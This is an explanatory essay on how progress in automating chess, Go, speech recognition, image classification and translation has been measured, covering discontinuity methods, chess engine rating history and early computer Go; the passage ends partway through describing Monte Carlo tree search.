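# Smooth and abrupt progress in the automation of skilled tasks: chess, Go, speech recognition, image classification and machine translation

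## How progress is measured and what counts as a jump

Since the 1950s, researchers have built programs to do tasks that take people years to learn, including playing chess and Go, transcribing speech, identifying objects in photographs and translating between languages. Performance on these five tasks is unusually well documented over time because programmers entered their systems in tournaments and public tests, and the organisers kept the scores. Chess programs improved at a nearly constant rate for decades, while speech recognisers hardly improved for years and then got much better in a short time. Forecasters who extrapolate trends in artificial intelligence therefore have reason to ask how often such trends continue, and whether there were warning signs before past trends broke.

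A progress curve plots the best performance anyone has reached on a fixed test against time. A plateau is a stretch in which the best result hardly moves despite continued work. A regime shift is the point at which a new method, or a new scale of spending, makes the old trend useless for predicting later results.

In these five tasks, the new method was often a neural network, while many older programs followed rules and formulas that people had written by hand. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixels of a picture, through layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To train the network, software runs an example through it, compares the output with the right answer, shifts each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. This process requires compute, the amount of calculation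 used to train or run a program. Graphics processors, chips first designed for drawing images on a screen, suit neural networks because they do many small calculations at the same time.

### The five measures

Chess players use Elo ratings, on which only the difference between two players has a meaning. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, contain a table that turns a difference into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives a formula that comes close to the table:

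E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The expected score is 0.5 when D = 0, 0.64 when D = 100 and 0.76 when D = 200. When D = 400, the formula gives 10/11, or about 0.91 (the table has 0.92), so the stronger player should score roughly ten points for every one the weaker player scores. An expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws. Ratings are valid only within the pool of players who produced them, so the rating of a program that has played only other programs cannot be reliably compared with human ratings.

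*Dan and Kyu ranks*, from the Japanese Go association Nihon Ki-in, lists amateur grades from 25 kyu, for someone who has barely learned the rules, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 8 dan. One grade is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone on the board for the weaker player at the start. On the scale in *Rating System*, from the online Go server KGS, a 2 dan who gives a 3 kyu four stones should have an even game. Professional grades lie closer together. To chart program strength on a single scale, Nick Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, assumes that a professional grade is worth a third of a stone and that a stone means the same at every level. This allowed Wedd to estimate a program's grade from handicap games. In 1997 three trainee professionals, whom Wedd counts as amateur 6 dan, each gave the program Handtalk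 eleven stones. One of the professionals won and two lost, which puts Handtalk at around 6 kyu. Treating all stones as equal simplifies the chart, but stronger players turn a small advantage into a win more reliably, so one stone is worth more Elo points near the top.

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate. *ASR Metrics*, from NIST, the American standards institute that ran many of the public tests, defines this as the number of words a recogniser inserted, dropped or replaced, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If someone says "put the kettle on now" and the machine writes "put a kettle on", it has replaced one word and dropped one, so the error rate is two in five, or 40 per cent. People make errors too, so a rate of zero does not represent human skill. The closed captions that people had typed for one of NIST's collections had an error rate of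 10.3 per cent. Rates from different recordings are hard to compare, and NIST warns of this for its own tests.

Translation is harder to score, since a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, compares the machine's output with one or more human translations. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words, with a cap so that repeating a common word doesn't raise the score. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. It runs from 0 to 1, though people often multiply it by 100. Small differences can represent a lot of work. Katja Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis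 on a translation system that had reached 0.37 where its competitors had 0.35. Davis was unimpressed until a specialist colleague explained how hard it was to gain 0.02.

Researchers score image classifiers by top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. The main contest, ImageNet, had a thousand possible labels, so five random guesses would miss the correct one 99.5 per cent of the time. Programs get five guesses because a photograph with one official label may well show several things.

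### Counting a jump in years

A rise of 200 Elo points and a fall of ten percentage points in word error rate have no common unit. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, converts such gains into years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units is a hundred years' worth of progress in five years, which makes a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which applied the method to 38 technological trends, classifies discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and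 those of more than a hundred years as large.

What counts as a jump therefore depends on the earlier rate of progress, and so on the line chosen for the old data. AI Impacts' researchers chose it by eye, within some rules. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had another shape, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen stretch instead of fitting a line to all of its points. They kept the existing trend after one surprising point, but started a new, faster one after two in a row. They assessed a new point only if there were at least two earlier ones. They also marked a discontinuity as "robust" only if the old trend had been clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

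The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential. AI Impacts found no such jumps when it assumed a hyperbolic trend, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The same change reduces the jump made by the steamship *Great Eastern* from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

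The method's results depend on how often performance was measured. Because it subtracts elapsed time, a century's worth of progress after a century without data counts as no discontinuity. If annual tests during that century had found no improvement, the earlier rate of progress could be near zero, and the same advance would count as a huge discontinuity. The ten-year threshold is also high for a fast-moving field. Where errors halve every two years, a ten-year jump means cutting them to about a thirtieth in one step. A five-year jump would surprise people working on the problem but still fall below the threshold. The 2012 ImageNet result could therefore have been a large advance even though AI Impacts, measuring it against two earlier years of data, reports no ten-year jump.

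### Four things that look like a break

The simplest kind of jump is a jump in level, in which one result is far above the previous trend and progress afterwards may well continue at the old pace. A forecaster who didn't anticipate the jump would then be wrong by a fixed number of years.

After a change of slope, the error in extrapolating the old trend keeps growing. AI Impacts recorded such changes separately from jumps, and the land speed record shows why. No car was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records, but the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled vehicles arrived.

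The curve may also turn upward because somebody spent more. Wedd's chart of Go programs compares programs that ran on very different hardware. At an event in November 2014 they ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo, from Google's company DeepMind, used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors in a match in October 2015. A fair comparison uses an input-adjusted trend, which is the progress one would expect given the changes in computing power, data, money and people. A rough adjustment is possible for Go because Grace collected experiments in which a program played copies of itself on weaker hardware. In the middle of the range, doubling the computing power gave a program about a 65 per cent chance of beating the undoubled copy, and further doublings added less and less. A smooth curve can also reflect rising inputs. The record for factoring large numbers grew by a steady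 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while the computing power used grew ten-thousandfold.

The last kind of break comes from the measurement itself. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps one of the main rating lists for chess programs, moved its tests to new machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. The average program gained 120 points, because several years of gradual hardware improvement entered the list all at once. A new leading program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared at the same time, and Grace could tell that part of the jump was real only because two other lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped. One of those two lists then dropped all its top programs by about 200 points at the start of 2012, which suggests a change in the rating method. Sparse or coarse testing also distorts the record. In the Ing Challenge, a prize contest that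 ran until 2000, the year's best Go program played young trainees at shrinking handicaps, and the record could change only in steps of two stones. It went from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't change for three years at another time, although the average improvement was slightly under one stone a year.

### Steady on one scale, abrupt on another

Even with perfect data, researchers must choose a scale for measuring progress. For example, suppose a hypothetical program gains exactly 50 Elo points a year on a champion whose own strength never changes. The last column converts the program's rating to a ratio, 10^(D/400), where D is the program's rating minus the champion's, so the champion is at 1.

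| Year | Rating relative to champion | Expected score against champion | Rating as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −600 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 4 | −400 | 9% | 0.10 |
| 8 | −200 | 24% | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 16 | +200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 20 | +400 | 91% | 10 |
| 24 | +600 | 97% | 32 |

Measured in Elo points, the program improves steadily. Its match results against the champion change more abruptly. It should take 36 per cent of the points two years before parity and 64 per cent two years after, so within four years it goes from rarely winning a long match to rarely losing one. The ratio column shows an even sharper change, rising by about 0.036 a year from year 0 to year 8 and then by 0.68 in the step to 1.0 in year 12. That step would take nineteen years at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts' method counts it as a discontinuity of 15 years. Fitting an exponential to the same column instead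 of a straight line gives a discontinuity of zero.

In a January 2018 post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward. Felten found the result "remarkably linear", although computing capacity and the efficiency of algorithms had both grown exponentially. The post argued against the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of intelligence. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten argued, exponential inputs produce only linear gains. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would rise over time T roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise objects that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions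 about growth.

Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten agreed that ratings can be exponentiated to give an "ExpElo", whose ratios predict scores exactly as differences in Elo do. The same method can turn any straight line into an exponential, or an exponential into a straight line. But Felten argued that Elo is the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before this argument began and the American federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

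That history shows that Felten did not pick a scale to suit his conclusion, but it does not show that 200 points is the same amount of skill at every level, and FIDE itself describes the rating scale as arbitrary. One reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that players can only be ordered from worse to better, so the growth rate of any number attached to that ordering proves nothing. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but held that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But error rates have the same problem, because going from 20 per cent to 10 and from 10 to 5 are equal steps if one counts halvings and unequal ones if one counts percentage points. Grace makes the point about translation, where one more point of accuracy near 90 per cent probably helps users more than one near 30.

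Performance ceilings and true plateaus remain under any change of scale. Felten illustrated a ceiling with an imagined chess player who errs on one move in a hundred, in games of fifty moves a side. About half of that player's games contain no error, and those should be draws even against a perfect opponent. If the player loses all the others, the score is still 25 per cent, which puts perfect play at most 200 Elo points higher. Changing the scale cannot create room for improvement above perfect play, or show improvement between two identical results.

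Whether a rising stretch of a graph is straight or curved depends on the scale, and someone who knows the whole history can always find a scale that straightens it. A forecaster can't do this, because they have to choose a scale before the next result comes in. Elo, Go grades, word error rate, BLEU and top-5 error were all in use before neural networks transformed the tasks they measure.

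## Chess: steady improvement from 1957 to the present

Chess has the longest record of the five tasks. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess, and soon afterwards Alan Turing devised a procedure for choosing moves. No machine of the time could run it, so Turing worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. By 1957 Alex Bernstein's program, running on an IBM 704 mainframe, could play a complete game at roughly the level of a human beginner. Since then the best programs have gained about 40 to 50 Elo points a year, while the hardware has gone through many generations and the method has changed completely once.

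### How a program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead at positions that could arise and estimates who stands better in each. This estimate, called the evaluation, is a single number, positive if White is better and negative if Black is. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical piece values: a pawn counts 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The program adjusts the total for such things as exposed kings, pieces with little room to move and far-advanced pawns.

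Suppose it is White's turn. The program lists White's legal moves and Black's replies to each, then gives the position after each reply a number, with higher numbers better for White. It assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so it assigns that number to the White move and picks the move with the highest. A deeper search works the same way. The program evaluates only the positions at the bottom of the tree of moves and carries the numbers upwards, taking the highest where White moves and the lowest where Black moves. Each move by either side adds one level to the tree.

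The tree grows fast because a typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. If every position had 36, a four-level search would end in 36 × 36 × 36 × 36, or about 1.7 million, positions, and a fifth level would multiply the work by 36.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as a full search while examining far fewer positions. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B. The program has examined all of Black's replies to A, and the worst for White leaves a score of +30. The first reply it tries to B wins a knight for Black and leaves −300. Black may have an even stronger reply, so B is worth at most −300. That is worse than A, so the program drops B without looking at the other 35 replies. Throughout the search, it keeps two bounds: alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the highest score Black can be forced to allow. It abandons a branch once it finds that the branch's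 value falls outside these bounds.

The saving depends on the order the program tries the moves in. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine every reply to both moves. Programs therefore search one level deep, then two, then three, and begin each round with the moves that did best in the previous round. With perfect ordering, the four-level search needs about 2,600 evaluations instead of 1.7 million. Over many levels, each additional level multiplies the work by 6 on average, the square root of 36.

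The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* credits the idea to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and independently to John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno. Simon, Newell and McCarthy also made well-known forecasts about chess, which turned out to be wrong.

Later programs reduced the multiple further. They search less deeply after moves that look poor, and they skip closer study of positions that are still winning after the opponent gets two moves in a row. Regan calculates that the first technique alone can bring the multiple below two. Either technique can make a program overlook something that plain alpha-beta would find when searching to the same depth.

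Each extra level of search multiplies the computing power needed by roughly the same amount. If that multiple is six, two extra levels take 36 times the computing power and three take 216 times. If each level also adds about the same number of Elo points, exponential growth in computing power will raise Elo ratings at a steady rate.

### Sixty years of ratings

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for this relation in the historical record, from Bernstein's program in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Their ratings come from games against people up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, while the number of positions they examined per second grew by 38 per cent a year. Across the 31 programs in the regression, ten times the computing power went with 242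 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in rating. (The same calculation for Go gives a similar slope but a much looser fit.)

Experiments from the 1970s provide a check on the regression's figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in speed. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other that differed only in how many levels they searched. Grace reports that each extra level added about 200 points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. She also cites an estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that searching one more level takes six times the speed. A tenfold increase in speed therefore adds log 10 / log 6 = 1.285 levels, or 1.285 × 200 = 257 points. The regression's figure is only 6 per cent lower. IBM's Deep Blue team assumed 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned the hardware to beat the world champion,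 Garry Kasparov.

The agreement is partly luck. Belle's gains per level shrank above 2,000 points, which was about the strength of the best programs in 1980, but the regression extends to ratings above 3,500. Games between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength. And because ratings and computing power both rose for sixty years, the regression's estimate of the effect of computing power includes the effects of anything else that improved, such as the software.

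Thompson, Ge and Manso therefore also compared the changes from one program to the next. For chess, they estimated a gain of 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, but changes in computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation. They note that this test is severe because it requires programmers to exploit new hardware immediately. The test bears on how much of the long-run trend is due to hardware, not on the trend itself. Individual programs also lay well off the regression line, with a typical error of 180 points, or nearly five years of progress at the average rate.

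The early ratings are based on few games. By Regan's count, people and notable machines played only a few hundred games under tournament conditions in forty years, and no single version of a machine played more than a dozen. Regan therefore rated the programs by comparing their moves with the analysis of a strong later engine, Rybka 3, and converting the quality of the moves into a rating. Some of the results are below, with margins of two standard errors.

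| Year | Program | Occasion | Rating from quality of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | CHESS 4.7 | Match with David Levy | 2,120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | US Open | 2,180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | Hitech | Open tournaments | 2,495 ± 270 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach | 2,780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Match with Kasparov | 2,850 ± 190 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Match with Vladimir Kramnik | 2,985 ± 160 |
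| 2015 | Jonny | World Computer Championship | 2,970 ± 110 |

Regan concludes that progress was steady and that the early estimates were basically right, but the error margins are wide enough that progress could have been quite uneven. Deep Thought's moves at Hannover in 1991 gave it a rating of only 2,205. The method also becomes less precise somewhere above 3,000, so it can't show whether programs really stopped improving after 2006.

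### The jump of 2008

On the Swedish rating list, which covers programs running on ordinary computers, the leading program gained a fairly steady 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The top rating jumped in 2008, when faster test machines and the program Deep Rybka 3 entered the list together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates that jump to four years of progress and finds none equal to ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

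Four years of progress is about 200 points, more than half of it from the new machines and the rest from better software.

Software progress was uneven even where the hardware stayed the same. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project, show two large steps between 2006 and 2013, both from new versions of Rybka, in 2006 and 2008. Twelve other changes of program are barely visible on the graph. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program in 2006. Yet ratings on the Swedish list hardly changed in the four years after the jump. In 2013, Grace described chess progress as smooth since the 1960s except for the previous five years.

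The longer record looks smooth again. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the Swedish list's top rating as 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020, an average gain of 47 points a year. A forecast that extended the 50-point annual trend from 2006 would have been about 200 points too low just after the jump and 44 points too high in 2020. From 1957 to 2006, the average gain was 43 points a year, if Bernstein's program is rated at 800. That rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for which AI Impacts could find no source, but an error of 200 points would change the average by only four points a year.

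### New programs on old machines, and old programs on new ones

Running chess programs on hardware from another period can separate the effect of better software from that of faster machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed two such experiments and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Running a new program on an old machine isolates the effect of better software. An old program on a new machine should fall behind a new program because it lacks both the better software and the adaptation to bigger computers.

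In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, using published benchmarks to match its speed to that of old computers. At 68 million instructions per second, it still played at a rating of about 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. A 486 desktop computer sold in 1994 could execute 70 million. With 2016 software and more memory than it would have had, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. By hippke's estimate, modern software was equivalent to at most a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in computing power, and the advantage was smaller on the even slower 386 machines.

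To measure the effect of faster hardware alone, hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested Rebel 6, which had a rating of 2,415 on a Pentium PC from 1994. Running on a rented server with about 200 times the computing power, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. It drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind, give or take 63. Its rating on the server was therefore 2,689, a gain of 274 points. Stockfish 13 on modern hardware was 1,215 points ahead of Rebel on its old PC, so faster hardware alone accounted for 23 per cent of the gap.

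A 200-fold increase is 2.3 factors of ten, so Rebel gained about 120 points per tenfold increase, half of what the regression found. Stockfish 3, from 2013, made better use of extra speed. It gained 189 points with eight times the computing power, half of the 379 points that separated it from Stockfish 13 on the CCRL list, and needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13. In the Stockfish developers' own matches between versions, the same gap is 631 points, which shows how much self-play inflates differences. All these games allowed seconds or less per move, and hippke assumed, without testing, that slower games would give the same result.

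These experiments explain how the historical line could stay straight even though Belle's gains were already shrinking in the 1970s. Any one program gains less from each further increase in speed. In the discussion under Christiano's proposal, hippke estimated that one doubling adds about 300 points on a very slow machine, 70 at the speeds at which engines usually run, and 30 after roughly ten doublings. But programmers kept replacing programs that had begun to level off with others that made better use of the new machines. Stockfish 8 lost about 550 points when moved from a modern computer to a 486, twice what Rebel gained when moved from a 486 to a modern computer. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different rating lists, but it fits Christiano's third category.

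It also means that no single percentage describes hardware's contribution. By hippke's estimate it was about half over ten years and 22 per cent over 25, while Grace, using other data, estimated about half over four decades. Some of what counts as software is also computation done in advance. Stockfish 13, for example, relies on an evaluation function that its developers trained on modern machines. Christiano wanted to exclude such aids, or at least measure them separately, because a programmer in the 1990s could not have afforded to produce them.

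The software gains were large by any of these accounts. Regan mentions a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

### What people expected

The best-known early forecast came from Simon and Newell, who told a meeting of operations researchers in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon (1998) confirmed the occasion in an email and added that the text appeared in print in 1958. They based the forecast on the general pace of research, citing programs that designed electric motors, composed music and played a fair game of draughts. They had no series of chess results to extend. The chess program they wrote with Cliff Shaw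 took more than an hour to make a move, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. A program first entered a human tournament in 1967, the year the forecast fell due and thirty years before Deep Blue's victory, and scored one draw and four losses.

In 1968 the chess master David Levy, who was rated 2,380 a few years later, bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, until 1977 Levy thought no program was good enough to be worth a formal challenge. He won the bet in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7 by 3½ to 1½ (Chessprogramming wiki). Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, eleven years after the bet's deadline.

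By the early 1980s, a forecaster could have made a better prediction with simple arithmetic. Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec, who tested programs and people on the same 24 positions, gave Belle a rating of 2,150 in a 1982 publication. The highest human rating up to then was Bobby Fischer's 2,785, which was 635 points higher. L. Stephen Coles later calculated in Dr. Dobb's that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. At that rate, programs would have reached Fischer's rating in 1998, or in 1995 at the Swedish list's 50 points a year. This calculation relies on hindsight because both rates were published later, but much of the data behind them already existed.

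Two teams that had built chess machines extrapolated future progress in 1990 and reached opposite conclusions. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built Hitech, ran extensive self-play experiments and wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world-championship play "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who had built Deep Thought, projected that a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 levels would reach a rating of 3,400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, used 480 purpose-built chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second. It lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997.

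Hsu's group was right about who would win but far too optimistic about the machine's rating. Estimates of Deep Blue's strength run from Moravec's 2,700 to 2,750 up to Regan's 2,850, at least 550 points below the group's forecast. Deep Blue searched about 13 levels, one or two fewer than the group had expected, which accounts for 200 to 400 points of the shortfall at 200 points a level. Diminishing returns from deeper search, which Belle had shown at seven levels, probably explain the rest. Berliner's group had been too pessimistic, although Deep Blue didn't strictly refute them, because its designers had improved its chess knowledge as well as its speed.

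Moravec's chart, which is sometimes also cited as a hardware forecast, dates from 1998, after Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. It shows ratings rising in a nearly straight line up to Deep Thought II in the mid-1990s, with Deep Blue well below the line. *ComputerChess History*, written before the defeat, predicted that fast hardware and sophisticated software would beat Kasparov within "a few years" and called the outcome inevitable.

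Six games are too few to establish that Deep Blue was the stronger player, though Regan's method rates its moves above Kasparov's both in that match and in the 1996 match, which it lost. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. Programs on ordinary computers passed the human rating record in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish rating list. The extrapolation from the early 1980s was within about two years of Deep Blue's 1997 win and about a decade too early for Rybka's rating.

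Some observers also underestimated how far computers would pull ahead. A writer quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess* said that computers had caught up with the top grandmasters but doubted that they would pull away, believing that the grandmasters were improving just as fast. Matches at the time were even, with Kramnik drawing 4–4 against Deep Fritz in 2002 and Kasparov drawing 3–3 against Deep Junior in 2003. But a program that gains 50 rating points a year on its opponents stays near parity for only a few years. Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

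### Neural networks and the ratings since 2017

Up to this point, every leading program had relied on an evaluation designed by people. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the strongest of these programs as the product of several decades of refinement by experts. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the program presented in the paper, started with the rules and learned the rest by playing against itself, an approach DeepMind had first used for Go. Its neural network evaluates each position and estimates which moves are worth examining. This takes much more calculation per position than a conventional engine uses, so AlphaZero examines far fewer positions.

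In a hundred games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) judged this a smaller achievement than AlphaZero's results in Go and in shogi, or Japanese chess. The score supports that view, since 64 points out of 100 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress on the Swedish list. By 2020, Stockfish 11, which still used a hand-designed evaluation, was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8, so conventional development had produced a similar gain within about three years. AlphaZero also ran on different hardware from its opponent, so the 100 points don't measure the new method alone.

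Stockfish's developers also adopted a neural network in 2020, starting with version 12. The network, which is small and designed to run on ordinary processors, evaluates positions, while alpha-beta search still selects which ones to examine. Any jump from this was modest, and results continued to follow the old trend despite the change in method. Stockfish gained 379 points on the CCRL list in the eight years between versions 3 and 13, or 47 points a year, and that includes the change to neural evaluation. Even if the network had produced the whole gain, the jump would have been equal to less than eight years of progress at the old rate.

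Neural engines depend more heavily on modern hardware than conventional engines do. In hippke's tests, Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a simulated 1990s Pentium. Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, reached the same rating with half the computing power. Some neural networks would not run at all on sufficiently old machines.

By July 2021 Stockfish was rated 3,547 on one list, 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. On CCRL's list for fast games it was rated 3,745 that month. The two ratings differ by nearly 200 points, so a single number means little at this level, where engines play almost only against each other. In August 2026, *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (Friedel, 2026) still treated 4,000 as a mark that no engine had passed. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software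 company ChessBase, predicted that none ever would.

Friedel bases this ceiling on the premise that chess is probably a draw with best play. Once an engine can draw any game, no amount of computing power will let an opponent beat it. Almost everyone in the field accepts the premise, and it does imply a ceiling, but Friedel doesn't derive the figure of 4,000. One reader replied that the rising share of draws between engines suggested a ceiling of 3,700 or 3,800.

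Regan's argument for a rating ceiling is the same one Felten illustrated with an imagined player. An engine that can draw a share d of its games against any opponent scores at least d/2, which limits how far above it anyone can be rated. Friedel's ceiling of 4,000 is 453 points above the 2021 Stockfish's rating of 3,547, and a gap of that size corresponds to a score of about 7 per cent for the lower-rated player. His figure would therefore be right if that Stockfish could draw one game in seven against perfect play. If it could draw more, the ceiling would be lower. At the historical rate of 37.6 points a year, ratings would rise from 3,547 to 4,000 by 2033, so progress must slow before then if Friedel is right.

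## Go before neural networks: stagnation, then Monte Carlo tree search

Go programmers had the same ever-faster processors as chess programmers, but for years they could not use them to make their programs play better. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more territory at the end wins. Gelly, Kocsis, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) estimate in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that a Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and that a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57 in chess.

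A four-level search of Go would end in 200 × 200 × 200 × 200, or 1.6 billion, positions, about a thousand times as many as in chess. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search multiplies the number of positions to examine by only about 14, the square root of 200, for each extra level in Go, compared with 6 in chess. If processors double in speed every two years, a chess program can search one level deeper after about five years and a Go program after nearly eight.

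That would have slowed progress but need not have stopped it. The bigger obstacle was evaluating positions. A chess program gets a fair idea of who is ahead by adding up the pieces. In Go, the player with less territory often has better-placed stones, and a stone from the opening may decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best evaluation formulas were about as accurate as a beginner at judging positions. Searching deeper only applied that beginner-level evaluation to later positions.

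In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good anticipated this trouble, calling the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" (quoted in the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*). Albert Zobrist's 1968 program, probably the first to play Go, could just beat a beginner. Jon Diamond's 1973 program, probably the first to use alpha-beta search, played at 20 to 25 kyu.

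### The record up to 2006

The Ing Foundation of Taiwan began sponsoring a yearly computer tournament in 1987. The winning program then played trainee professionals in the Ing Challenge, which offered larger prizes for wins with smaller handicaps, up to more than a million US dollars for a win with no handicap. Programs won only the prizes for handicaps of eleven stones or more. By Grace's figures, the record improved by a little under one stone a year, though very unevenly.

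The handicap results made the programs look stronger than they were. Go Intellect, which won the World Computer Go Championship in 1994, lost all three games against young players who gave it fifteen stones. Handtalk won two games out of three with eleven stones in 1997, but a year later strong players could still beat a program whose weaknesses they knew after giving it 25 to 30 stones. Handtalk's estimated grade of 6 kyu describes its play against people who had not worked out how to exploit it.

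Nick Wedd's chart on computer-go.info combines many such games. Each game gives only a rough limit on the program's strength. A program that wins was probably no more than a grade weaker than its opponent, after allowing for the handicap, and one that loses was probably no more than a grade stronger. Besides the differences in hardware, Wedd warns that the human grades come from national associations and Go servers whose scales differ considerably, and that the program in a given match may have been a grade or so below the best of its day. Grace reports that David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, considers estimates from before programs played on the KGS server poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

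Even so, the accounts agree that Go programs gained little from faster processors in the years just before 2006. Wedd dates this period from about 2000. The British Go Association says that programs were still improving in 2006, but more slowly, and blames algorithms that made poor use of extra speed. The strongest programs of this older kind were ranked 6 kyu on KGS, the grade Wedd had estimated for Handtalk in 1997. The two figures come from different scales, so they don't rule out some improvement over those nine years. But at a gain of one stone a year, the programs would have reached 4 dan by 2006.

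### Judging a position by playing it out

Because a finished game of Go is easy to score, a program can avoid the hard task of judging an unfinished one. It plays the position out to the end many times, with random moves for both sides, and counts how often each side wins. The physicist Bernd Brügmann applied this Monte Carlo method to Go in 1993. The individual games are terrible, but a side with a large advantage tends to win even when both players blunder.

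Simple random playouts can badly overrate a move that has only one good reply. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply among 200. A random opponent plays that reply in about one game in 200, so the move looks excellent. Running more playouts doesn't fix this, because it only estimates the same misleading average more precisely.

Monte Carlo tree search corrects this by remembering which replies did well and trying them more often. Rémi Coulom published the method in 2006 and used it in the program Crazy Stone. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related algorithm, UCT, in the same year. The program keeps a tree of positions, with a count of playouts and wins for each, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

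1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the tree downwards, choosing the highest-scoring move for whichever side is to play, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree.
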